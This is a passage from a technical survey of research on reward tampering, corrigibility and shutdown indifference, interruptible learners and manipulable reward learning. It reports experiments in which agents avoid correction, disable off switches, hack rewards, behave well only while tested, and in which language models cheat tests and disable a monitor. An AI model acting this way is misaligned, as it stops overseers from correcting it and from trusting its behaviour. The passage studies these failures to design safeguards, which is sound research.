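Everitt and colleagues find that the optimal agent gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the parameter tiles. By its initial function, even standing still for the whole run (0 per step) is better than being corrected (−1). In this case, current-reward optimisation removes the incentive to corrupt the function but makes the outcome worse for the designer, who loses 2 per step, compared with 1 per step from a standard agent that tampers with the function.

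The agent protects its reward function because it is the present one, whether or not it is correct. If the function had started out correct, the same agent would have protected it against accidents and intruders and delivered the diamond.

This also causes trouble for designers who expect the function to improve over time. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that if an agent's utility function changes as it learns what people want, a realistic agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove a built-in tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility. A TI-ignoring agent, which plans as if its present function would govern all its later actions, lacks this particular reason to resist such changes.

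### Screening what a learner learns from

The theorems apply to planners, but a learner such as Q-learning never evaluates a change to its reward function before it happens. Opryshko and colleagues adapted current-reward optimisation to such learners in a method called Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL).

The learner trains on a store of past experiences, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. MCVL treats adding an experience to this store as a possible self-modification. It copies the learner twice, then trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of updates (5,000 by default in the gridworlds). It simulates both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores each by

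R̂(s₀, a₀) + γ R̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ).

Here R̂ is the learner's present model of the reward and Q is its present estimate of later returns. MCVL holds both fixed during the comparison. If the copy trained with the new experience scores at least as high as the other copy, MCVL stores the experience. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode. To save time, it runs this check only when the reward received differs noticeably from R̂'s prediction.

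In a version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a copy of the agent that trains on the +10 reward the switch assigns to a rock learns to push rocks. R̂ still values rocks at −1, so this copy scores lower under R̂ and MCVL rejects the experience.

The copies had to be trained for many updates. When Opryshko and colleagues instead compared the policy before and after each single update, the check didn't reliably prevent hacking. One update hardly changes the policy, and by the time the behaviour does change, the reward model and the value estimates have already shifted in its favour.

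Suppose each copy's score is within ε of its true expected return, meaning its return under the intended reward. Then MCVL provably never accepts an experience that lowers the true return by more than 2ε compared with leaving it out, and never rejects one that would raise it by 2ε or more. The bound is 2ε because the two scores can be wrong in opposite directions, each by at most ε.

If the simulation is exact, ε is at most

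((1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q,

where ε_R is the largest error in the reward model and ε_Q is the largest error in the value estimates. With the default settings, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, this is about 15.7 ε_R + 0.21 ε_Q. A reward model accurate to 0.01 and value estimates accurate to 0.5 would give an ε of about 0.26, so one accepted experience could cost up to 0.53. The guarantee covers a single decision, and nothing in it prevents small losses from many accepted experiences from adding up.

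### Results on seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs per task. They compared it with the same learner without the check and with an "Oracle" that learned from the intended reward. The learners without the check exploited the flaws. MCVL's final performance was comparable to the Oracle's on all seven tasks.

In a simpler experiment, they froze the reward model after initial training and let the learner keep learning from the model's predictions without any check. This is the plainest form of current-reward optimisation, since the learner keeps judging everything by the function it had at the start.

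| Task | Source of unintended reward | Frozen reward model, no check |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays +5 but draws the agent into moving a box the wrong way | Matches the Oracle |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut carries its penalty only when a supervisor is present | Falls far below |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered | Falls below |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes rocks pay +10 | Matches the Oracle |
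| Reacher, a robot arm | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps pays +50 | Matches the Oracle |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Hitting the ground hard at speed pays ten times the contact force | Matches the Oracle |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | Running fast with the front end low pays a bonus | Matches the Oracle |

So in five of the seven tasks, most of the benefit came from having a good reward model and keeping it. The check made a clear difference in Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten runs without it did worse than the Oracle's worst run. The comparison isn't fair in Tomato Watering, because MCVL succeeded there only after the experimenters supplied a simulation unaffected by the bucket. That task involves input tampering, and protecting the reward function doesn't help if the agent applies it to false information.

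The check made training on the simulated robots 1.8 times slower for Reacher, 3.0 times for Ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah. A common alternative is to penalise the learner for departing from a policy known to be safe. In Rocks and Diamonds, Opryshko and colleagues found that no penalty size ranked the Oracle's policy above both the safe policy and the hacking policy in any of the ten runs.

### The need for clean starting data

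MCVL needs initial experiences that contain no hacking, because its reward model has to learn the task's normal rewards before it can detect a departure from them. In Box Moving, MCVL with no initial training performed like the unprotected learner. Some runs avoided the hack after as few as 100 initial training steps, and all ten did after 300, although most had not learned the best policy by then.

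For the robots, the experimenters collected clean data from random movements, since a robot moving at random is unlikely to run fast enough or hold still long enough to trigger the flaw. In the gridworlds, random exploration soon finds the hack, so they collected the data in a version of each world without the flaw. A designer can build such a version only after identifying the flaw, and might then be able to fix it directly. Opryshko and colleagues suggest human demonstrations, simpler tasks or filtered data as other sources, but didn't test them.

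The clean version of the environment must also resemble the real one. Increasing the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, a purely visual change, made MCVL detect hacking less consistently because the reward model's predictions became inaccurate.

If the initial data reward the wrong behaviour, MCVL preserves that error. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. A reward model trained on that game would assign high reward to collecting boosts, so MCVL's check would not reject the behaviour. The same would apply to a learner whose initial data came from the gridworld with the wrong starting function. Its reward model would assign more reward to delivering rocks, so after a visit to the user MCVL would tend to discard the experiences that could teach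 the learner to deliver the diamond.

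## Can an agent be made neither to seek nor to resist a change of reward?

A TI-considering agent protects its reward function because it foresees that it would act differently under another one. A TI-ignoring agent chooses each action as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions, so it doesn't plan for a change. If the function does change, the agent acts on the new one.

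Both agents score the future by the present function and differ only in the future states they predict. In the causal influence diagram of a TI-ignoring agent's plan, no arrow runs from Θ₂ to the action A₂, so no path leads through Θ₂ to a reward that the agent counts. By the path rule, the agent therefore has no incentive to cause or prevent a change in Θ₂. Everitt and colleagues need only two of their three assumptions for this result, that the function is private and that it is state-based. They don't need the third, that the function is uninformative about the world, because the agent plans as if it would never observe its later functions.

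In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a TI-considering agent walks around the user, but a TI-ignoring agent takes the direct route to the rocks across the user's tile because it expects to keep collecting rocks whatever the user does. It has no incentive to visit the parameter tiles. Crossing the user's tile corrects its reward function, and it then delivers the diamond as the designer intended.

This outcome depends on the map, because a TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but doesn't seek them. If the user's tile were in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there. It would deliver both rocks, and the designer would lose 2 per step.

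### Accidents and unfinished work

An agent with no incentive to change its reward function may still change it by accident. Suppose the function starts out correct and the diamond parameter's tile lies on the shortest route to the diamond. A TI-ignoring agent walks across the tile, which sets both parameters to −1, and then delivers nothing. The "ignorant" chess agent plans in the same way. A TI-considering agent would go around the tile. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the function from accidents is more important than letting the user change it.

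An agent that ignores a coming change also won't prepare for it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a system that its operators stop for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. The operators would want it to prepare its work for the interruption, but an agent that plans as if nobody will ever stop it has no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that getting an agent to prepare may need a completely different solution.

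### Safely interruptible learners

TI-ignoring planning grew out of Orseau and Armstrong's work on agents that people interrupt during learning. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes inside or get more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay inside, although nobody meant to change its task.

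Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. Let π be the agent's own policy and π_INT the policy that an interruption imposes, such as standing still. The agent then acts according to

θ · I · π_INT + (1 − θ · I) · π,

where I is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the agent complies with the call. θ has to start below 1, because an agent that always stopped in certain places could never explore beyond them, and it rises towards 1 over time. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any I and π_INT, some such schedule for θ lets π approach the best policy for a world without further interruptions.

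A small example shows how an agent can fail this test. The discount factor is 0.5. In state 1, action b pays 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a pays 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, a pays 1 again, but an interruption can force the agent to take b, which pays 0. Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and always taking b in state 1 is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the value of always trying to take a falls below 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays in state 1, where nobody interrupts it.

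Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealised agent can be safely interruptible on average over time, even if it learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but the proof shows that being very capable doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning is safely interruptible without modification, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. Its update uses the highest of the estimates for the next actions, as if the agent will choose the best one. In the example, its value for action a in state 1 is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, however often someone interrupts the agent in state 2.

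Sarsa, a closely related method, replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action that the agent actually takes next. If an interruption forces a bad action, the low estimate for that action lowers the estimate for the previous one. A Sarsa agent can therefore learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by using an action sampled from the agent's own policy in the update, even when an interruption makes the agent do something else.

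They attributed the difference to Sarsa learning "on-policy", which means it estimates the value of the policy it is following, while Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that learning on-policy doesn't determine whether an algorithm accounts for interruptions. They compare two on-policy versions of Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa samples the next action from the agent's policy and ignores interruptions, as Q-learning does, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took and so accounts for them. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep changes that earn more reward, also account for interruptions.

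Langlois and Everitt trained agents with all four methods in two small gridworlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky on the way for a small reward, but many of its moves are then random.

| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
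| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No method behaved well in both cases. A method that ignores changes to its actions ignores them whether they come from a supervisor or from whisky. The designer can separate the two by recording the move the agent chose while drunk, instead of the random one it made. The randomness then counts as part of the environment, and Q-learning can learn to avoid the whisky. However, someone must recognise the hazard beforehand, and the approach works only if the change to an action depends only on the agent's policy in that state.

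In a third experiment, an agent chose whether to act in a simulation or in reality. Completing the task gave a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward gave 1 and 3, respectively. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor tested its policy in the simulation. If the agent exploited the flaw there, the supervisor stopped it, with a penalty of 3. The environment switched the agent's choice of setting 10% of the time.

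| Method | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent would have earned 1.8. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well during testing and exploited the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they exploit the flaw where the supervisor can see it.

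These experiments concern changes to an agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the results carry over to reward functions, so that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some forms of Sarsa naturally TI-considering. Whether this holds for Q-learning depends on which function supplies the rewards. If the function in force at the time supplies them, the agent learns that it gets more reward under an altered function, and taking the maximum over later actions doesn't prevent this. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, it would learn to step on the diamond tile. To make it TI-ignoring, a designer would have to score all its experience by the present function, and rescore it whenever that function changed.

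### Compensating the agent

Another way to make an agent indifferent is to compensate it for what it loses. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts from a scenario in which a person with a finger on a detonator watches an AI system whose motives nobody fully knows. The detonator alone doesn't make the system safe, because the system could try to take control of the explosives or the person. It would have no reason to try if the explosion made no difference to its utility.

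Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, work this out for a shutdown button. The agent takes an action a₁, sees whether its programmers press the button, and acts once more. U_N is its utility function for normal operation and U_S its utility function for shutting down. They ask for a combined function under which the agent

- shuts down if someone presses the button,
- has no incentive to prevent a press,
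- has no incentive to cause one,
- builds other agents only if they also obey the button, and
- otherwise maximises U_N.

Simply using U_N without a press and U_S after one doesn't work. If normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown 2, the agent gains by protecting the button from the programmers. If shutdown is worth 15, it gains by getting them to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. The indifference method adds a compensating term to U_S:

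f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

With values of 10 and 2, the compensation is 8, so the agent expects 10 in either case. It won't give up any reward to change the probability of a press.

The agent also won't accept even a slightly lower U_N to keep the button working. Suppose it writes control software for heavy machinery. Software that obeys the button gives U_N = 9.9 and U_S = 0. Software that ignores it is slightly easier to write, so U_N = 10, but a shutdown would then be a disaster, with U_S = −100. The compensation rises from 9.9 to 110, so the disaster doesn't lower the agent's expected utility. The agent expects 10 if the software ignores the button and 9.9 if it obeys, so it writes software that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in U_N and however great the harm.

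The formula has another flaw. The agent's expected utility is always E[U_N | no press; a₁], so it can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when the news is bad. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. An agent that builds a small arm to press the button on tails expects 10, because if the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads. A TI-ignoring agent wouldn't build the arm. It predicts that it would keep pursuing U_N after a press, so tails is worth 0 to it whether or not the button is pressed. But it has no more reason than the compensated agent to spend resources on software that obeys the button.

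Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a variant that gives fixed weights of 75% to normal operation and 25% to shutdown, whatever the true probability that the shutdown button is pressed. If an asteroid is almost certain to hit Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if it hits. The asteroid then misses in every future without a press, so the plan scores well even though the danger is unchanged. Treating the press as imposed from outside would cut its connection to the asteroid, but the agent might then reason badly about a world in which the two are connected.

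Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply compensation directly to a change of reward function. If the agent is to maximise R until some time and R′ from then on, it receives a one-off payment at the change:

C = (best expected future reward under R) − (expected future reward under R′ with its actual policy).

In one example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves and loses 1 if a check finds that it gave a wristband to someone underage. People check 1% of the time. Giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough earns about 0.50 per guest, while giving them to everyone earns 0.99. The compensation cancels the later reward from drinks, so only the expected penalty affects the robot's choice while it is handing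 out wristbands. That penalty is 1/300 if it gives them only to guests who look old enough and 1/200 if it gives them to everyone, so it chooses the first policy.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent compensated in this way acts optimally for R before the change and for R′ after it. They concede that the arrangement isn't stable, since the agent neither gains nor loses by deleting C from its program. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of R′, which would make keeping C slightly better for the agent than deleting it.

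### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) defines a goal G as a reward function R and a discount factor γ, and includes the agent's current goal in the state. The goal can be updated through designated channels, such as an official shutdown signal. A goal is corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive such updates never changes which actions are optimal.

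The transformation turns an existing goal into a corrigible one. The agent first gets the ability to refuse any designated update at no cost, so each action now has two versions: a₀ refuses updates and a₁ accepts them. The new goal has a discount factor of 0 and the reward function

R_C(s, aᵢ, s′) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ · 1(i = 1).

Q_G(s, a₀) is the return the agent would get under the original goal if it took action a, refused updates and kept pursuing that goal. The agent receives this amount whether it refuses or accepts. The last term adds a small bonus δ for accepting.

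In a version of Hudson's shutdown example, a target gives a reward of 100, and each step before the agent reaches it multiplies that reward by 0.95. The direct route takes 5 steps and crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request 90% of the time. A detour of 9 steps passes a button that disables the tile. With δ = 5, the values are as follows.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
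| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 77 | 77 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 8 | 82 |
| Detour to the button, refuse shutdown | 63 | 63 |
| Detour to the button, accept shutdown | 63 | 68 |

If the agent with the original goal couldn't refuse, it would take the detour, since 63 is more than 8. Once it can refuse without losing reward, going to the button only wastes time. The new reward then gives the direct route its full 77 even if the agent accepts, and the bonus δ makes accepting better than refusing. The size of δ doesn't matter in theory, because the bonus is the same on every route. A large reward for shutting down, by contrast, might lead the agent to walk back and forth over the tile until it triggered a request.

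### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson's main result, Theorem 3.1, is that the transformed version of any basic goal G is corrigible. A goal is basic if its reward doesn't depend on which goal the agent has. According to the theorem, if Condition 1 also holds, some optimal policy for the transformed goal takes the same actions as an optimal policy for G, apart from accepting updates, and earns the same expected reward by G's standard until the first update request.

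Condition 1 requires the agent's actions to have the same effects on the environment whatever its goal, though the chance that the goal itself persists may vary. The condition fails if people treat the agent differently because of its goal. Hudson expects this difference in treatment to favour the transformed goal, since people will probably cooperate more readily with an agent that accepts corrections.

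The proof of corrigibility assumes a discount factor of 0, so the agent picks the action with the highest R_C. This reward depends on what would happen if the agent refused, in which case no designated update would take effect. Guaranteeing that the goal survives updates therefore doesn't change the calculation.

The new goal counts only one reward, but that reward is a forecast of the whole future under the original goal, so the agent still acts with the same foresight. If the original goal favours gathering resources or causing damage, so does the new one. (Methods that train a short-sighted agent on a person's approval use a person's forecast instead.) Hudson acknowledges that an agent could do serious harm before anyone requests an update, or block updates as a side effect. The agent could also block updates whenever doing so doesn't reduce its reward. For example, if the button lay on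 the direct route, pushing it would be as good as leaving it alone.

The transformation has an advantage over TI-ignoring planning. Changes that arrive outside the designated channels still lower Q_G if they would make the agent act worse as judged by its original goal. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, with the user's tile as the designated channel, a transformed agent would cross that tile on the way to the rocks and accept the correction, but would avoid accidentally stepping on a parameter tile. It would also resist a person who tried to stop it in an emergency through an undesignated channel.

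An extension penalizes the system for creating an agent that doesn't accept updates, and makes the penalty larger than any possible gain. This addresses the problem of the heavy machinery, but assumes that someone can list the actions that create such agents.

### Goal tampering

Hudson defines goal tampering using a cap on the value of any outcome in which the agent's goal has changed. The cap is what that outcome would be worth if the goal had stayed the same. If the cap changes which actions are optimal, the goal incentivises goal tampering. This is true of the standard agent in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, because flipping the diamond parameter raises its reward from 2 to 3 per step, and a cap of 2 would remove its reason to do so. Walking around the user doesn't count, since the agent does this to keep its reward function. Hudson treats that as a failure of corrigibility, whereas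 Everitt and colleagues call both flipping the parameter and avoiding the user tampering.

The transformed goal gives no incentive for goal tampering, because the agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. The action can therefore affect only later rewards, which the agent gives no weight. Hudson proves that this holds under Condition 1 even if training goes slightly wrong and the agent comes to value the reward number itself, as long as the number is correct while the goal is unchanged. The proof doesn't cover an agent that has learned to care about later rewards.

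### Experiments with the transformation

Hudson tested the transformation in a gridworld with two shutdown tiles, only one of which was a designated channel. Each tile had a button that disabled it. The agent was supposed to disable only the undesignated tile, then walk to the target and accept any designated request on the way. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times. The table gives the share of test runs that ended with an accepted shutdown. The highest possible share was about 90%, because the tile sent requests 90% of the time.

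| Training | Both tiles active | Only the designated tile active |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Standard | 6.3% | 7.8% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6.3% | 7.8% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 1.6% |

The agents that couldn't refuse instead pushed the button for the designated tile in 63% of runs with both tiles active and 80% of runs with only the designated tile active. When neither tile was active, the transformed agents always reached the target, so the transformation did not visibly impair their performance.

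The gap in the table overstates the effect of the incentives. The large reward for shutting down was four times the reward for reaching the target, so an optimal agent would have accepted shutdown, but these agents rarely did. Hudson had first trained all the agents on examples of refusing shutdown, and the later training evidently didn't undo this. The transformation gives a bonus for accepting at every step, which is easier to learn from than an occasional large reward.

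In a second gridworld, agents picked fruit, and picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that made them avoid unripe fruit from then on. Where fruit was plentiful, transformed agents accepted the update in 98% of cases and standard agents in 5%. Agents given a large reward for accepting did so in 96% of cases where fruit was plentiful, but in 74% where it was scarce, compared with 95% for transformed agents. Agents that couldn't refuse the update mostly avoided the supervised fruit.

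Hudson also described the transformed goal to language models in their instructions, without further training. The models had coding tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. Models given the transformed goal still cheated, but they disabled the monitor far less often than models told to pass the tests without getting caught. However, their instructions explicitly said not to disable the monitor, so the result is better evidence that models follow such an instruction than that training with the transformed reward would produce the same behaviour.

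## Can an agent steer the process by which it learns its reward?

A TI-ignoring agent accepts a correction but doesn't plan for it. An agent that is unsure of its reward function and expects to learn more about it from people's answers and choices can plan for corrections and even seek them, since it does better once it knows what to aim at. But its actions may affect what it learns. If one possible reward function is easier to satisfy than another, the agent may get more reward by acting so that it learns the easier one.

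Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function and maximises it during the same run. Over n steps it takes actions and receives observations, which together make up a complete history, h. Each candidate reward function R gives a number, R(h), to every complete history. A reward-learning process, ρ, is a rule that assigns a probability to each candidate once the history is complete:

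P(R | h, ρ).

The function that the agent ends up with determines its reward, so the expected reward of a policy π is

Σ P(h | π) × [Σ P(R | h, ρ) R(h)],

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions.

This definition deliberately includes processes that few people would call learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that accompanies the paper, gives the example of a coin lying on a rock. An agent starts at even odds on heads or tails. In an hour, it can go and look at the coin, and it will take whichever side it last saw as the answer. This sounds like learning, since the agent updates on an observation, but the agent can also choose the answer by turning the coin over.

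The sum in square brackets is a fixed function of the history, so the agent behaves just like an ordinary agent with that function as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from this function alone whether the agent can manipulate its learning; that requires examining the learning process.

### A child asks a parent

The running example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as final. Banking provides rewards more easily, so the banker reward function, R_B, gives 10 and the doctor reward function, R_D, gives 1, whichever parent the child asks. The learning rule stays the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents' answers.

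| What the child believes | Expected function after asking the mother | Expected function after asking the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on either career | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
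| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

A process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same for every policy at every point in the run, and riggable otherwise. The expected reward function is a weighted average of the candidate reward functions, so "half banker, half doctor" is a function that gives 5.5. The process in the third row is riggable because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

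An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. There has to be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions given only the environment, μ, such that for every history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can then reveal facts about the environment that determine the reward function, but can't change the function those facts imply. In the first row, the relevant fact is the career both parents favour, which the child can learn by asking either of them.

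No such rule exists in the second row. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", this world is still possible and the child is certain of R_B, so η would have to give R_B probability 1 in this world. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", η would have to give R_D probability 1 in the same world for the same reason, but R_B and R_D can't both have probability 1.

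The same argument applies whatever the child believes. The process is uninfluenceable only if the child is certain that the parents agree. It is unriggable whenever the two parents are equally likely to say banker. If the mother is 60% likely to say it and the father 50%, asking the mother is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, while asking the father is worth 5.5. The child would then give up as much as 0.9 to ask the mother instead of the father.

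In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey suggests an analogy with medical trials. Uninfluenceable learning is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient, and unriggable learning is like a treatment whose effects average out to zero. In the second row, switching from the mother to the father changes the answer in two of the four worlds, once in each direction.

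### A chess player that inverts its goal

Effects that average out to zero can still be large, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets a reward of 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

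The process is unriggable, because each function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent makes the swap. But the agent can choose which function goes with which side, and after a swap it gets its reward when its own side loses. Against an equally strong opponent who is trying to win, and ignoring draws, an agent that plays honestly gets 0.5 on average, while one that swaps and then loses on purpose gets nearly 1.

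### Sacrificing reward with certainty

A riggable process can lead to stranger behaviour. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", as in the third row of the table, and both reward functions now deduct 1 if the child asks the mother.

| Action | By the banker function | By the doctor function | Function the child then adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker |
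| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor |

The child asks the mother because that earns 9 by the banker function, while asking the father earns 1 by the doctor function. Yet asking the father is better by either function. A child who had the banker function from the start would ask the father and get 10. This child accepts 9 because it gets the banker function only by asking the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this relative to another if, from some point in the run, every possible outcome of the other policy scores higher than every possible outcome of the first, according to every reward function the process could produce.

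They prove that an optimal policy for an unriggable process never does this. If some other policy did beat the optimal one in this way, then each reward function would have a threshold below every score the better policy could get and above every score the optimal one could get. These thresholds extend to weighted averages of reward functions. Because the process is unriggable, both policies have the same expected reward function, and so the same average threshold. The better policy's value would be above that threshold and the optimal policy's below it, which contradicts the assumption that the optimal policy has the highest value.

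Theorem 7 gives a partial converse. A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each function with another while preserving weighted averages.

The proof takes the last point at which two actions lead to different expected reward functions and builds new functions around it. In the child's case, the banker function could become one that gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and the doctor function one that gives −1 and 0 respectively. Both now give 1 more for asking the father. But asking the mother installs the first function, so the child gets 1, while asking the father installs the second, so the child gets 0. The child therefore asks the mother. The other direction follows from the earlier result, since relabelling an unriggable process leaves it unriggable.

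The theorem allows for riggable agents that waste no reward. The child, for example, loses nothing according to either reward function if there is no deduction for asking the mother. But the theorem shows that only the particular rewards prevent the waste, and a designer usually has an agent learn its reward function because the right rewards are unknown.

### When unriggable learning is as good as uninfluenceable

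By Theorem 4, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that makes the same predictions about observations and has the same expected reward function after every complete history. The same policies are therefore optimal for both. The counterpart may need a larger set of possible environments, but the set of all deterministic environments is always large enough.

The proof constructs the counterpart one step at a time, starting from the reward function the agent expects before it acts. For each deterministic environment, it then adds the shift in expectation that each of that environment's responses would cause, including responses to actions the agent never takes. Because the process is unriggable, the possible shifts from any one action average to zero, so the responses the agent never sees don't affect its expectations.

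For the child with four equally likely worlds, the construction gives the following functions.

| World | Reward function in the counterpart |
|---|---|
| Both say banker | 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D |
| Both say doctor | 1.5 R_D − 0.5 R_B |
| They disagree | 0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D |

If the mother says banker, the first and third functions are equally likely, and their average is R_B, as it should be. But nobody proposed a function like 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D, which penalizes the child for succeeding as a doctor.

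Under the same construction, the chess player's optimal policy is still to swap its reward functions and lose on purpose. The construction adds worlds in which the way the coin lands depends on whether the agent has made the swap. In the worlds where the swap has no effect on the coin, the constructed reward is a constant 0.5, so the agent's only reason to play one way or the other comes from worlds that a realistic model would exclude. The theorem shows that the two kinds of process can produce the same behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is good.

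Even when a learning process is uninfluenceable, the agent may also learn the wrong fact. *Learning and manipulating learning* adapts the riddle of two guards, one truthful and one who always lies, and has an AI ask them whether people prefer cake or death. If the AI immediately asks a random guard and adopts the answer, it learns a real fact about the world, but only about what that guard would say. A more careful AI first works out which guard is truthful and asks that one, but it can manipulate this process. If death would be easier to provide and the truthful guard is likely to say cake, the AI does better by never becoming certain which guard is truthful, or by forcing the truthful guard to say death before the AI becomes certain.

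Koen Holtman, commenting on the post, objects that an uninfluenceable process can still leave an agent with a reason to manipulate its teacher. Suppose the process always settles on a function that rewards the teacher's smiles. The agent can't affect which function it learns, but it can get a high reward by drugging the teacher to smile. Holtman concludes that uninfluenceability needs further constraints to keep the agent from using the teacher's mind as a means to reward. The agent in this example is gaming a bad reward function, and removing the incentive to rig the learning process does not prevent that.

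### The parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues set the example in a four-by-three grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. Money is just north of the start and a stethoscope is just south. The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both deduct 0.1 per move. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer determines its reward function. If it never asks, each function still has a probability of one half.

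They compared this standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose reward function is the one it would have learned by walking straight to the mother. They scored both agents by treating the mother's answer as correct. For each set of beliefs, they ran Q-learning 1,000 times. The table gives the values of the resulting optimal policies.

| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own count | True reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
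|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, then does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, with even odds on either career | Asks the father, then does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

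In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but still has to hear it, because only an answer in its history makes it certain of the banker function. The visit takes four extra moves. Going straight to the money would earn more reward under both functions, so the visit is another sacrifice of reward with certainty.

In the second row, the agent scores higher by its own calculation if it avoids learning. Taking the money without asking earns it half of 10, minus the penalty for one move, while asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope would earn only 0.7. So it doesn't ask, even though it knows the answer, and it gets nothing that the correct reward function rewards.

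The third row is the unriggable case. The agent asks the father because he is nearer, which saves two moves. Half the time the parents agree, and the agent averages 5.2. The other half, it follows the wrong answer and gets −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. The problem here is that the agent chooses which parent to ask based on convenience. This doesn't bias it towards banking, since both parents are equally likely to recommend that.

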